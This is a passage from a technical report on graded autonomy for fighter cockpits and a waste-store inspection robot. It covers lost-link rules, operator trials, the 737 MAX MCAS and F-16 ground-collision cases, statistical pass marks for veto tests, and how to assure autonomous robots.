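| Flight control | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Ground-collision avoidance | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | Stays at 4 |
| Re-planning the mission | No immediate change | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
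| Defensive aids | Stays at 3 | 3 to 4 | Stays at 4 |

The aware pilot mostly needs to know which way is up. In his timeline, the aircraft rolls more than 90 degrees to the left with its nose slightly down. The computer tells him "Roll right" and "Pull up", and he recovers the aircraft himself. The incapacitated pilot's aircraft keeps rolling to 145 degrees, and its nose drops to 18 degrees below the horizon. The computer then raises flight control to level 4, warns "Brace, brace" and flies the recovery.

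The timelines do not always match this plan. For the incapacitated pilot, the plan puts all the defensive aids at level 4, including manoeuvres, but his timeline drops the avoidance manoeuvre to level 2, as in the unaware pilot's storyboard. He would then have to fly the manoeuvre himself just after regaining consciousness. Two triggers probably conflict here, since his condition raises the level of automation and the fuel shortage lowers it. A contract has to state which trigger takes priority. The timelines for the aware and incapacitated pilots also print the change in electronic countermeasures as "3 to 2", although the text gives it as 3 to 4. This is probably a misprint, but the same error in a contract loaded on an aircraft would make the jammer depend on a pilot who couldn't respond.

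### Whether the pilot keeps authority

This question has become more practical since 2002. According to *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a document from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), manufacturers are increasingly fitting crewed aircraft with systems that can change course without the crew if the pilots are incapacitated.

Taylor and colleagues let the computer act only on plans that have the pilot's "implicit or explicit" consent. The pilot can also override an automatic recovery with the stick or by voice, report his condition on a panel, and see the computer's estimate of his condition.

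"Implicit" consent is the weaker part of this answer, because a pilot who left a default unchanged while planning the mission has not clearly agreed to it. With 30 tasks and several permitted levels for each, most pilots would probably leave many defaults unread. A reasonable compromise is to require explicit consent for every change from level 3 to level 4 or 5, and to accept defaults for the rest.

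Even a pilot who explicitly consents to a rule cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. He might agree to an automatic climb away from the ground without considering that the climb could take him into a missile's range while he is unconscious.

A disoriented pilot poses the opposite problem, because he can still revoke an action but may be wrong to. If false signals from his inner ear make a diving aircraft feel level, the start of a recovery may feel like an unwanted climb, and he may cancel it. Taylor and colleagues do not discuss whether the computer should then obey, which could let the aircraft hit the ground, or refuse, which would break the level 4 rule that he can revoke an action. A partial remedy is for the computer to accept the cancellation but announce the recovery again as the aircraft nears the ground, so that he would have to repeat the mistake to stop it.

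The computer may also misjudge the pilot's condition. Suppose the pilot is incapacitated in 1 of every 1,000 periods that a monitor checks, and the monitor detects 99% of these cases but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal periods. Out of 100,000 periods, it would correctly report 99 of the 100 cases of incapacity and wrongly report 999 of the 99,900 normal periods. Only about 9% of its reports would be right, so a contract that raised levels on this evidence alone would usually do so when the pilot was healthy.

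Taylor and colleagues guard against this by combining several modules. If a second monitor, watching the aircraft, were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 91% of the cases in which both agreed would be genuine. But in a fighter their errors are unlikely to be independent. A pilot who dives hard to escape a missile is under stress, ignores the route display and puts the aircraft in an unusual attitude, so both monitors could be wrong at once for the same reason.

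Taylor and colleagues report no error rates for detecting disorientation. They expected systems that could distinguish its three types to be feasible "in the near future" and wrote that the countermeasures would follow "provably correct" plans. Engineers could prove some things about a contract, for example that it never selects a forbidden level or leaves two triggers in conflict, but those proofs would not show that the computer had correctly judged a pilot to be unconscious.

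Triggers are also a security problem. In *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, which presents work by Honeywell for NASA, Driscoll warns that assistance software with access to most or all of the crew's controls can introduce significant safety and security hazards. Under a contract, an attacker could take a decision away from the pilot by falsifying the reading that triggers a change of level, without needing access to those controls.

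### How changing levels goes wrong

The simplest fault is flicker, in which the level keeps changing because a reading hovers around a threshold. Vogl and colleagues describe adaptive systems that take over more work when the pilot is overloaded and return some of it when the workload is low, to keep the pilot engaged. Suppose the robot's operator approves each container when she has time, but the robot chooses for itself when her workload score goes above 70 out of 100. Successive scores of 68, 72, 69 and 71 would change the level three times. Separate thresholds, such as 75 for raising the level and 65 for lowering it, would prevent these changes.

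Separate thresholds can still fail if changing the level also changes the operator's score. Suppose her score rises to 78 when she approves containers and falls to 62 once the robot takes over. If the robot returns the job at 62, her score climbs back to 78 and the robot takes over again. This cycle repeats endlessly even though the readings are accurate. The lower threshold has to be well below 62, perhaps at 55, so that the job returns only when her other work has eased.

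A minimum dwell time also helps. It keeps each level in force for a set period, such as five minutes, but should delay only changes that can safely wait. A jet's ground-collision avoidance can't be held at level 3 for five minutes just because it has recently reached that level, but it can stay at level 4 for five minutes after a recovery. In all three disorientation timelines, the levels that go up never come back down, so Taylor and colleagues leave open how long the extra automation should last.

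Several changes at once are harder to follow than one. In the unaware pilot's storyboard, four levels go up and one goes down shortly after he has shown signs of overload. Designers can make changes easier to follow by grouping them into a few named sets that the operator learns in training. One message, "Link-lost rules", is easier to absorb than ten separate levels. If changes have to be announced individually, those that reverse what happens when the operator doesn't respond should come first.

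An operator may not notice that a level has changed. The cockpit's messages had five degrees of prominence, from background information to compelling alarms. "Check altitude" appeared at the second-highest degree, while notices of changed levels appeared somewhere in the lowest three. This is the right priority for a pilot close to the ground, but it makes the notices easy to miss, so the display should keep showing the current level after the message has gone.

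Requiring the operator to acknowledge a notice is a stronger remedy, but it doesn't prove that she understood the notice, and it doesn't suit every change. If the robot raises a level because she has stopped answering, it cannot wait for her acknowledgement. A workable rule is that a change which lets the robot act without her reply takes effect only after she acknowledges it, unless her silence or a lost link triggered the change.

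Sudden handover is the most dangerous fault, because the operator gets control when the situation is already difficult. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* that she has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which may take longer than if she had been doing the job herself. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving the operator ample warning and a clear reason whenever automation gives up control.

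Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation consult the person before it reaches its limit. In their example from air traffic control, two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to pass too close together. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it too near a neighbouring controller's airspace, and the software has no authority to negotiate that. It therefore requests a decision from its own controller on this one point and keeps the rest of the task. It also calculates the last moment at which the turn would work, which is her deadline for answering. The software times its request according to how busy she is, but always presents the same level of detail so that she knows what to expect. Nylin and colleagues developed the idea using a scripted simulation, because software this autonomous does not yet exist in air traffic control.

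The inspection robot could use the same approach when its tracks slip. At present, it stops without warning at the far end of an aisle once slip passes the 15% limit. If it alerted the operator at 10% and prompted her to choose between finishing the row and returning, she could decide while it could still do either.

### A contract for a lost link

Losing the link brings most of these faults together. It changes many levels at once, the operator may not receive the notice, and a weak signal can drop out and return. The contract below is for the waste-store robot and uses invented figures.

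**Trigger.** The console sends a signal every second, and the robot replies. The link counts as lost if the robot receives no signal for 10 seconds, which is longer than the usual gaps in the signal at the far end of the store. When the operator is driving by remote control, the robot stops after 2 seconds without a command.

**Changes of level.** The robot applies all of the following changes together.

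| Decision or function | Default level | With the link lost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at an obstacle | 5 | 5 | Continues as before |
| Correcting for wheel slip | 5 | 5 | Continues up to the 15% limit, then stops and stores a report |
| Backing away from a suspected leak | 5 | 5 | Backs away and stores the alarm |
| Following a taught aisle | 5 | 5, on the way back only | Retraces its route |
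| Turning back | 4 | 5 | Turns back without a veto window |
| Choosing the next container | 5, within an approved row | Suspended | Finishes the current measurement and chooses no more |
| Driving past a container that sticks out | 3 | Suspended | Withdraws any proposal and stays clear of the gap |
| Approaching a suspected leak | 2 | Suspended | Stops, then backs away |
| Freeing a stuck robot | 1 | Suspended | Stays still with its motors off |
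| Starting a round | 3 | Suspended | Stays in its dock |

PACT has no level for a suspended task, so the contract has to state that nobody may carry it out until the link returns.

When the link is lost, turning back is the only decision whose level of autonomy rises, since nobody can use its veto window. The level for driving past a protruding container does not rise, because losing the operator doesn't make the robot any better at judging gaps. If the gap is on the only way home, the robot waits clear of it until the link returns or a recovery team arrives. This caution also limits what an attacker could achieve by jamming the radio, since the robot would only stop inspecting and turn back.

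Suspending the robot's choice of containers is more debatable, since the robot normally chooses without asking. If the link often fails at the far end, a robot that turns back each time will never inspect the containers there. The contract could instead let the operator approve a particular row for inspection without a link, with the robot storing its photographs until it is back in range. The team would then need evidence that the robot can work safely when nobody can interrupt it.

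If the robot loses its link, it drives back to the last place where the link worked and waits there for up to five minutes. If the link is still down, it goes on to the dock. It leaves earlier if its charge approaches the amount it needs to reach the dock.

**Notice, query and override.** The robot can't report any of this while the link is down, so the console has to detect the loss separately. It displays the robot's last known position, the rules now in force and the time by which contact should resume. Suppose the robot needs 10 seconds to declare the loss, up to 60 to finish a measurement, 80 to drive 40 metres back into range and 30 to confirm that the link is working again. Contact should then resume within three minutes. If it doesn't, something else is probably wrong. A link can also fail in one direction, so that the operator still receives pictures from a robot that isn't receiving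 her commands. The console should therefore show the robot's own report of the link's condition rather than rely on the video. A separate radio channel that carries only a stop command would preserve some ability to override.

The robot discards any approval that it received before the break but hasn't acted on. Without this rule, an approval given at 10:02 to enter a gap could take effect at 10:09, after somebody had moved the container.

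**Return of authority.** After the signal returns, the default levels apply again only when the operator takes back authority. Once the link has worked without interruption for 30 seconds, the robot stops somewhere safe and sends its position, its charge, any stored alarms and a list of what it did alone. The operator reads this and presses a key to take back authority. An automatic reply from the console doesn't count. The robot then has to make any earlier proposals again. If she doesn't respond within five minutes, or the charge runs low, the robot continues to the dock at level 5. It also returns to the dock after losing the link three times in one round, even if the link has returned, because otherwise it could spend the whole round driving in and out of range.

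## Testing whether operators can use the authority they are given

The contract for a lost link works only if the operator can read a list of what the robot did alone, understand it and take back authority within five minutes. Only trials with people can show whether operators can do this, and whether they can use their authority to approve actions at level 3 and veto them at level 4.

### PACT's own record

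Very little published evidence shows how well people perform with PACT. Phil O'Dell's flights in the March 2001 demonstration showed that the scheme was feasible, but not that it helped. He was also unusually well prepared. Taylor and colleagues thank him for his operational input during the project, and he flew the storyboard repeatedly, so he probably knew when each missile would appear. In the printed timeline, the pilot has about six seconds to deal with an option to jam, an option to turn and two announcements about chaff. A squadron pilot seeing those messages for the first time might not manage to veto anything.

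The project also produced an experiment on advice, which Taylor and Dru-Drury published as a chapter in 2001. It examined how the reliability and salience of aiding information affect people's assessment of a situation on a map. Taylor and colleagues cite it when explaining why the cockpit's messages came in five degrees of prominence. A designer can make advice more reliable or prominent without changing who decides, so the experiment is relevant to presenting messages at any PACT level, but it did not compare the levels.

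Around 2007 QinetiQ flew trials in which one pilot directed several uncrewed aircraft. Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* describes how Andy Blythe, flying a Tornado fighter, also managed three simulated aircraft and a converted airliner that stood in for an uncrewed aircraft. The four organised their own search for moving targets on the ground. Blythe prioritised the targets and authorised the simulated bombing, which would be level 3 on PACT. David Walker, the team's technical leader, said in The Engineer's *Flight plan* that they particularly wanted to see how the extra job would affect the pilot's workload. Blythe said it demanded no more of him than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod.

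His opinion is useful, but he is only one test pilot. Flight International gives no workload measurements or comparison between levels, so the trials are evidence for the aircraft and software together, not for PACT. BAE Systems and QinetiQ have since returned to the idea with a Typhoon fighter in Project Hera. When Janes reported on the project in 2025, all the trials had taken place in simulation, with flights expected in 2026.

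### When the automation stops working

Researchers have learned much more from experiments on other scales. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had students choose routes for a car. Some students had no help. For others, an expert system recommended a route, acted with the student's consent, acted unless the student vetoed it, or did everything itself. These conditions correspond closely to PACT levels 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, except that PACT's top level lets the operator interrupt.

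The expert system then failed, and the students had to carry on alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had never had help. Conditions that kept the student involved reduced this slowdown. The students with more automation took in the basic information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was because these students had shifted from working problems out to watching a machine do so. This supports the concern that an operator who approves a robot's returns with one press of a button may stop thinking about the battery. But picking a route on a screen is much simpler than supervising a robot, and the students had little at stake.

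Endsley and David Kaber followed this in 1999 with a larger scale of ten levels. Thirty people dealt with moving targets on a radar-like display in a simulation where the automation failed several times. In normal running, people gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but they then recovered less well after a failure. When the person and the computer both generated options, performance was worse than when either did so alone, perhaps because comparing two sets of options takes time. This matters for a team that picks PACT level 2 as a cautious compromise, because advice can slow an operator down without improving the decision.

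In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation generally went with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. On PACT that boundary falls at about level 2, the first level at which the computer recommends an action without being asked, so every level that offers the operator a ready-made decision carries the higher risk.

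### When the automation is wrong

In most of those experiments the failure was obvious because the help stopped. Operators have more trouble when a robot keeps making proposals and one of them is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment on this problem by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid that sometimes missed an event and sometimes recommended an action that the correct instrument readings contradicted. Students with instruments alone responded to 97% of the events that the aid missed, but students with the aid responded to only 59%. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong recommendations.

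A robot's operator faces two separate risks. She may not notice when the robot fails to announce a return that it should have announced, or she may approve a return that makes no sense. Students who have just learned a task will probably be easier to mislead than experienced operators, but experienced operators may be less likely to check because they have seen the robot be right hundreds of times.

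The reliability of advice changes how people use it. *Automated decision aids* compared advice that was right 75% of the time with advice that was right 95% of the time. Participants mostly weighed the less reliable advice against their own reading of the task, but tended to let the more reliable advice count directly towards the decision. When they overruled wrong advice, they took longer to reach the correct answer than they would have without any advice.

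A time budget for the veto will be too short if it is based on how quickly operators agree with the robot, because they only need the veto when they disagree, and disagreeing takes longer. If a test makes a quarter of the robot's proposals wrong, operators will be warier than they would be with a robot that is wrong one time in 20, so the test will overstate how well they use the veto.

Testing operators with automation that errs at a realistic rate takes many trials. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close, some unaided and some with advice that was 90% reliable. Even when 10% of the advice is wrong, hundreds of assisted decisions per person yield only dozens of wrong recommendations. Few robotics teams could ask each operator to make that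 many decisions.

### Who starts the handover

Changes of level need testing as well. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators performed four simultaneous tasks on a simulator. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over a task when the workload rose. In some sessions the aviators chose whether to accept the handover, and in others the software imposed it. The display either showed the automation's state and its reasons or hid them. Each aviator tried all four combinations of handover and display.

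Voluntary handovers preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation much better, with an effect size (η²) of 0.58, where anything above 0.14 is conventionally considered large. Aviators also trusted the automation more appropriately when the handover was voluntary, and spent less time checking on tasks they had handed over.

The transparent display increased workload (η² = 0.35), which Vogl and colleagues had expected it to reduce. The aviators also understood and predicted events better when the reasons were hidden. The best combination was a voluntary handover with an opaque display, and the worst was a forced handover with a transparent one.

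In PACT terms, the change of level is itself made at level 3 in a voluntary handover and at level 5 in a forced one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking the operator before raising a level whenever there is time. It fits less well with the same laboratory's earlier review, which recommended giving her a clear reason for every change. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to announce the change in a few words and explain it when she asks, as the Cognitive Cockpit did. Vogl and colleagues also suggest giving explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight.

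I would not extend the case for opaque displays to proposals that may be wrong, because an operator cannot spot a bad reason that she never sees. The size of these effects is also uncertain with only 24 aviators, and the desktop tasks lack much of what makes a cockpit or a control room demanding.

### The dispute over levels as predictors

If the pattern in the meta-analysis held everywhere, a designer could predict an operator's performance from the level. Kaber has defended a version of this hope. He accepted that individual experiments give conflicting results and that researchers should study more realistic work, but he wanted to keep and refine the levels because he thought they were handy and designers had nothing better.

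Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied operators in realistic simulators for some 20 years, disagreed. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students. They set out the results of those four and add an experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the measure improved consistently with more automation, −1 means it got consistently worse, and 0 means the researchers found no trend.

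| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Performance after returning to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | 1 | No figure | No figure |
| Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Serving military personnel | 0 | No figure | 0 |
| Calhoun and colleagues (2009) | Military personnel outside their own specialism | −0.82 | No figure | 0 |
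| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | No figure | 1 |

Routine performance improved in one experiment, got worse in another and showed no trend in three. In the nuclear simulator, situation awareness rose as the operators' procedures became more automated, the opposite of the laboratory pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the levels have little predictive value for complex work. They doubt that finer levels would help, because they suspect the concept itself is at fault. They report that practitioners are split. SAE has adopted levels for driving automation, but several airlines dropped rigid definitions of levels after using them in service. A speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

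Jamieson and Skraaning's table is strong evidence against using levels as a look-up table, but much weaker evidence that the dangers found in the laboratory disappear in real work. Only one of the five experiments has a figure for performance after a return to manual control, which is where the meta-analysis found the most worrying losses. The zeros are also hard to interpret. The ranking method treats two levels as equal unless the difference between them is statistically significant, so a study with few participants can produce a zero even if automation made a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this method too, but used it so that their result could be compared with the others.

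After the nuclear experiment was published in full, Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that it was not a proper test of the pattern. Among other things, they objected to the kind of automation, how the experiment assessed situation awareness and the possibly inadequate number of operators. They called for more research in such settings.

The student experiments can isolate the effect of a level, because everything else stays the same, but they cannot show how large that effect will be for trained people. The realistic experiments include training, teamwork and professional habits, any of which may compensate for a risky level, but this makes it difficult to tell what caused a result. Someone grading a robot can sensibly use the laboratory work as a list of what may go wrong, but needs a trial to find out whether it does go wrong with a particular robot and its operators.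 Kaber and his critics would probably accept this, since both want research to move closer to the problems designers face.

### Two aircraft that take over the controls

Two systems already in service show how much it matters what the pilot has to do when the automation is wrong. Both act without waiting for the pilot's approval, so they are closest to PACT level 5.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above avoiding a collision. The system therefore waits until the last moment, after almost any conscious pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

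In 2016 the Air Force released a recording of one such recovery. A student pilot blacks out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dives steeply while his instructor calls on him to recover. The aircraft pulls itself out of the dive, and the student regains consciousness. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots, and the total has probably grown since.

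This is the safety net that fast-jet pilots were reluctant to accept in the 1990s, and much of their objection is met because it acts so late. The count of saves is persuasive evidence for unconscious pilots, because it is hard to see how they would otherwise have survived. It does not show how often the system pulls up unnecessarily, or whether pilots then override it correctly. But the saves did not depend on the pilot using any authority, and an unnecessary recovery would usually leave the pilot climbing away from the ground, with time to take over.

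On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected the trim with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. The pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser motor, but Boeing had left the system out of their manual.

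In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting off the motor.

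In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut power to the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

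That disagreement over how much weight to give the crew's actions doesn't alter the finding most relevant to a robot's designer, which the NTSB had published in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to interpret several problems at once. A congressional committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, whereas the assumed response time was four seconds.

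PACT level 5 also requires that the operator know whether a function is on and receive a warning when it fails, but the Lion Air crew had neither for MCAS. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and never gives a command too strong for the pilot to counter with the control column. These changes make a wrong action less likely and easier to survive, so how quickly the pilot reacts matters less.

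### What to inject and what to measure

A test of operators should therefore reproduce the whole fault, including its alarms, and include people who do not know what is coming. The participants should be the operators who will run the waste-store robot, or people with the same training, and never its developers. They should work at the real console for long enough to get bored. A simulated robot is good enough for most of the trial and avoids putting a real one at risk.

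The team then introduces problems into otherwise normal rounds. The pass marks in the next table are invented, and the team should set its own before anyone takes part.

| Injected problem | PACT level | What the operator should do | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot proposes to enter a gap that the picture shows is too narrow | 3 | Refuse | Share of wrong proposals approved | No more than 10% |
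| The robot announces an unnecessary return because of a faulty battery reading | 4 | Veto it | Share of vetoes that reach the robot within the 60-second window | At least 95% |
| The same announcement reaches the console 30 seconds late | 4 | Veto it, or interrupt the return | Time until the robot stops | Within 20 metres of where it started |
| Three robots send requests within ten seconds, one of them urgent | 3 and 4 | Answer the urgent one first | Share of urgent requests answered in time | At least 95% |
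| The robot fails to announce a return when its charge is low | 4 | Notice and command the return | Charge remaining when the operator acts | Always enough to reach the dock |
| The link returns after the robot has backed away from a leak by itself | Handover | Find the stored alarm and keep the robot away from the leak | Time until the first correct action | Within five minutes in at least 90% of trials |

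The trial also needs plenty of correct proposals, because otherwise an operator who refuses everything would score perfectly on avoiding wrongful approvals. A reasonable limit would be for her to refuse no more than 10% of the gaps that are safe to enter.

The team should measure response times from when the robot sends its message to when it stops, because the veto window has to cover that whole period. In the 60-second window, the message, the stop command and the halt take 3 seconds in total, which leaves the operator 57 seconds. If one response in ten takes longer than 57 seconds, the robot will carry out 10% of the wrong returns, even if the average response is quick. The team should also count announcements that got no response as failures, rather than leave them out because they have no response time.

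At level 4, an operator's silence might mean either agreement or inattention, but if the announced return is plainly wrong, the only correct response is a veto. Testing the same decision at levels 3 and 4 will show how many proposals operators miss at each level. These numbers had to be assumed in the earlier comparison of expected losses.

The team can measure recovery after a handover by pausing the simulation when the operator takes back authority and asking her where the robot is, what it did alone, and what it will do next. These questions correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. Her answers would show whether she understood the situation or pressed the right key only because it was the only one lit.

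### A worked example

About 5% of the robot's proposals to enter a gap are wrong, and each wrong entry loses 100 hours of staff time. If operators approve a share *a* of the wrong proposals, the expected loss per request is 0.05 × *a* × 100, or 5*a* hours. If the store's managers will accept a loss of half an hour per request, *a* must be no more than 10%, which gives the pass mark in the table.

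The team recruits 16 operators. Each receives 100 proposals, 5 of them wrong, over two sessions of two and a half hours. This keeps the robot's real error rate and gives 80 wrong proposals in all. However, a proposal arrives every three minutes, far more often than in the store, so operators may read them less carefully than they would there. Making a quarter of the proposals wrong would take only an hour per person but would put operators on their guard.

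The operators approve 4 of the 80 wrong proposals and narrowly fail the test. The team set its pass mark as a true rate of no more than 10% with 95% confidence, but operators with a true rate as high as 11% would still approve 4 or fewer of 80 about one time in 20. Many teams would report a pass because the observed rate of 5% is half the permitted rate. The expected loss could be 0.55 hours per request instead of the 0.25 calculated from the observed rate.

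The next table shows how many wrong proposals a trial needs for this pass mark. Its last two columns show why a small trial is also unfair to good operators.

| Wrong proposals in the trial | Wrongful approvals allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% | 93% |

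With 29 wrong proposals, operators who are twice as good as they need to be will fail the test about three times in four. Even with 76, they will fail slightly more often than not. Someone planning a test has to estimate how good the operators are likely to be and choose a number of proposals that gives them a fair chance of passing. The number rises quickly for stricter limits, and showing that at least 95% of vetoes arrive in time takes 59 trials with none late.

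These calculations also assume that every proposal is an independent test, but each operator answered five of them, and people who are careless once tend to be careless again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are. If *r* is 0.2, the 80 trials are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, which makes the result even less certain. Recruiting more operators is therefore better than giving each one more proposals.

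The team should look at individual results too. If one operator made three of the four wrongful approvals, the 5% average would not show that she had approved three of the five wrong proposals she saw. Her results have to stay in because the store will employ people like her, even though leaving them out would reduce the total to 1 in 75 and turn the failure into a pass. The team could exclude them only if it had already decided that operators must qualify individually and would keep anyone who failed away from the console.

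A team may also be tempted to keep testing until the figures improve. Nine more wrong proposals, all correctly refused, would bring the total to 4 in 89 and the upper limit to just below 10%. A team that stops whenever the result looks good will eventually pass operators who should fail, so the plan has to set the number of trials.

The first wrong proposal each operator meets is worth analysing separately because it is the closest to real service. After that, operators know that the robot can be wrong. If 2 of the 16 operators approved their first wrong proposal, the observed rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 34%. Further analysis can't make that estimate more precise, so a team that wants to know how operators respond to surprise has to test more people.

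If an operator fails the trial, the easiest remedy may be to change the display. The console could show the measured clearance beside the robot's width, so that the operator is less likely to approve sending a 75-centimetre robot through a 70-centimetre gap. If that doesn't help, the team can move the decision to level 2, where the operator has to steer through the gap herself and may notice how narrow it is. Either change needs another trial, preferably with operators who have not seen the trick before.

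## Assuring high-autonomy robots differently from remotely controlled ones

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The same machine can need quite different evidence depending on whether it or its operator decides where it goes. A remotely controlled robot makes no choices of its own, so someone assuring it barely needs to consider how often it chooses wrongly. For a high-autonomy robot, they need evidence of this as well as a successful operator trial, which shows only that people at the console can catch enough of the robot's mistakes.

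Suppose the waste store has two identical tracked robots. An operator drives one by remote control, while the other chooses its own containers and decides when to turn back.

| Question | Remotely controlled robot | High-autonomy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where it goes? | The operator, moment by moment | The robot, within limits that people set beforehand |
| What can fail? | The machinery, the sensors, the link or the operator | All of these, and the robot's perception, plans and choices |
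| What must the team test? | Whether the picture is accurate, the robot obeys commands and the operator is competent | The same for anything the operator can still command, and whether the robot's own choices are acceptable |
| What happens without a link? | It stops, and someone may have to fetch it | It follows its lost-link rules, and nobody can correct it |
| Who is accountable? | Usually the organisation that employs the operator, or the maker if the equipment was faulty | Still a person or an organisation, but the maker and the user may dispute which |

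Fisher and colleagues list three ways to check a remotely controlled robot: physical tests, operators' feedback on the system, and simulations that also serve as training. They point out that the precision of the work puts operators under stress, partly because they cannot reach the machine to correct a mistake.

A competent operator makes up for whatever the designers forgot to specify. Nobody has to tell a trained driver to stop if a colleague is lying in the aisle. When the robot makes the decision, someone has to foresee that case or show that the robot would handle it acceptably. Fisher's group expects greater autonomy to need much stronger verification, since there is no person to fall back on when a decision is difficult.

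The two cases overlap when a remotely controlled robot loses its link to the operator. A tracked robot can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, and Fisher's group warns that in the worst case it could become an "uncontrolled missile". The aircraft needs onboard software that can take over and keep it safe. A remotely piloted aircraft may therefore need some of the same evidence as a high-autonomy robot, at least about how it behaves while the link is down.

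### Who answers for the robot's decisions

*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the international standards body ASTM, defines accountability as the obligation to answer for an action. It argues that only a person or organisation can have this obligation, however much authority people delegate to software. For aircraft, it expects the organisation running the flights to remain accountable, because that organisation buys, configures and maintains the automation. Similarly, an airline that sends an engine to an outside repair shop is still accountable for whether the work gets done.

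By that reasoning, the store's managers would have to answer for a robot that neglects a row of containers. But the comparison with a repair shop is weaker than it looks, because an airline can check a repair against a manual, while the managers may have no way to check how a planner ranks containers. ASTM accepts that accountability requires oversight and some transparency, and it expects the maker to define what the automation can and can't do. It leaves open whether the maker or the user should be accountable.

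The white paper also describes a shift, as robots become more autonomous, from operational assurance (procedures and training) to design assurance (how engineers design and build the product). If the managers close an aisle on Tuesdays, they can email a remote operator. With an autonomous robot, the maker may have to change the software and test it again, so the managers need to know how long that takes before they rely on the new rule.

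### Reactions, rules and principles

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* divides an autonomous system into three layers so that each can be certified on suitable evidence. The reactions layer handles fast feedback from the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer uses the kind of judgement that pilots call airmanship to deal with situations that the rules don't cover, or where following them would do more harm than breaking them.

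One example is an uncrewed aircraft that is about to crash. If it obeys its geofence, a boundary it must not cross, it will come down in a populated area. It could instead tell air traffic control that it will cross the boundary, and come down where nobody lives. A good remote pilot would cross it, and software that replaces the pilot also has to rank avoiding populated areas above obeying the geofence.

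The inspection robot's slip correction is a reaction, and its need for approval before entering a gap is a rule. It would need a principle if smoke filled the aisle and the only way out led through an area closed to robots. The designers could avoid this problem by making the robot stop and call for help in any unfamiliar situation, but this works only where stopping is safe. The framework treats a robot vacuum cleaner in much this way, since switching it off deals with nearly everything that can go wrong.

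Evidence is hardest to obtain for the principles layer. Researchers have mathematically checked some agents that reason about ethical principles, but the 2020 paper found no proposals for testing this layer. Teams should probably keep their robots out of situations that call for principles when they can.

### What a pilot's licence takes for granted

The framework also includes a process for setting the software's requirements. If the job needs a licensed person, the software should show the competence that the licence tests. The team examines the licence, the abilities that examiners assume everyone has, the relevant laws and the reasons for breaking them, and any controls designed for human hands and reaction times.

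Tests designed for human operators usually have to change when software takes over the operator's role. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise everything and have to reason about the subject. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply them, so examiners need to test it with scenarios instead. Examiners may also worry about a human pilot being aggressive or conceited, but they don't need to assess software for these personality traits.
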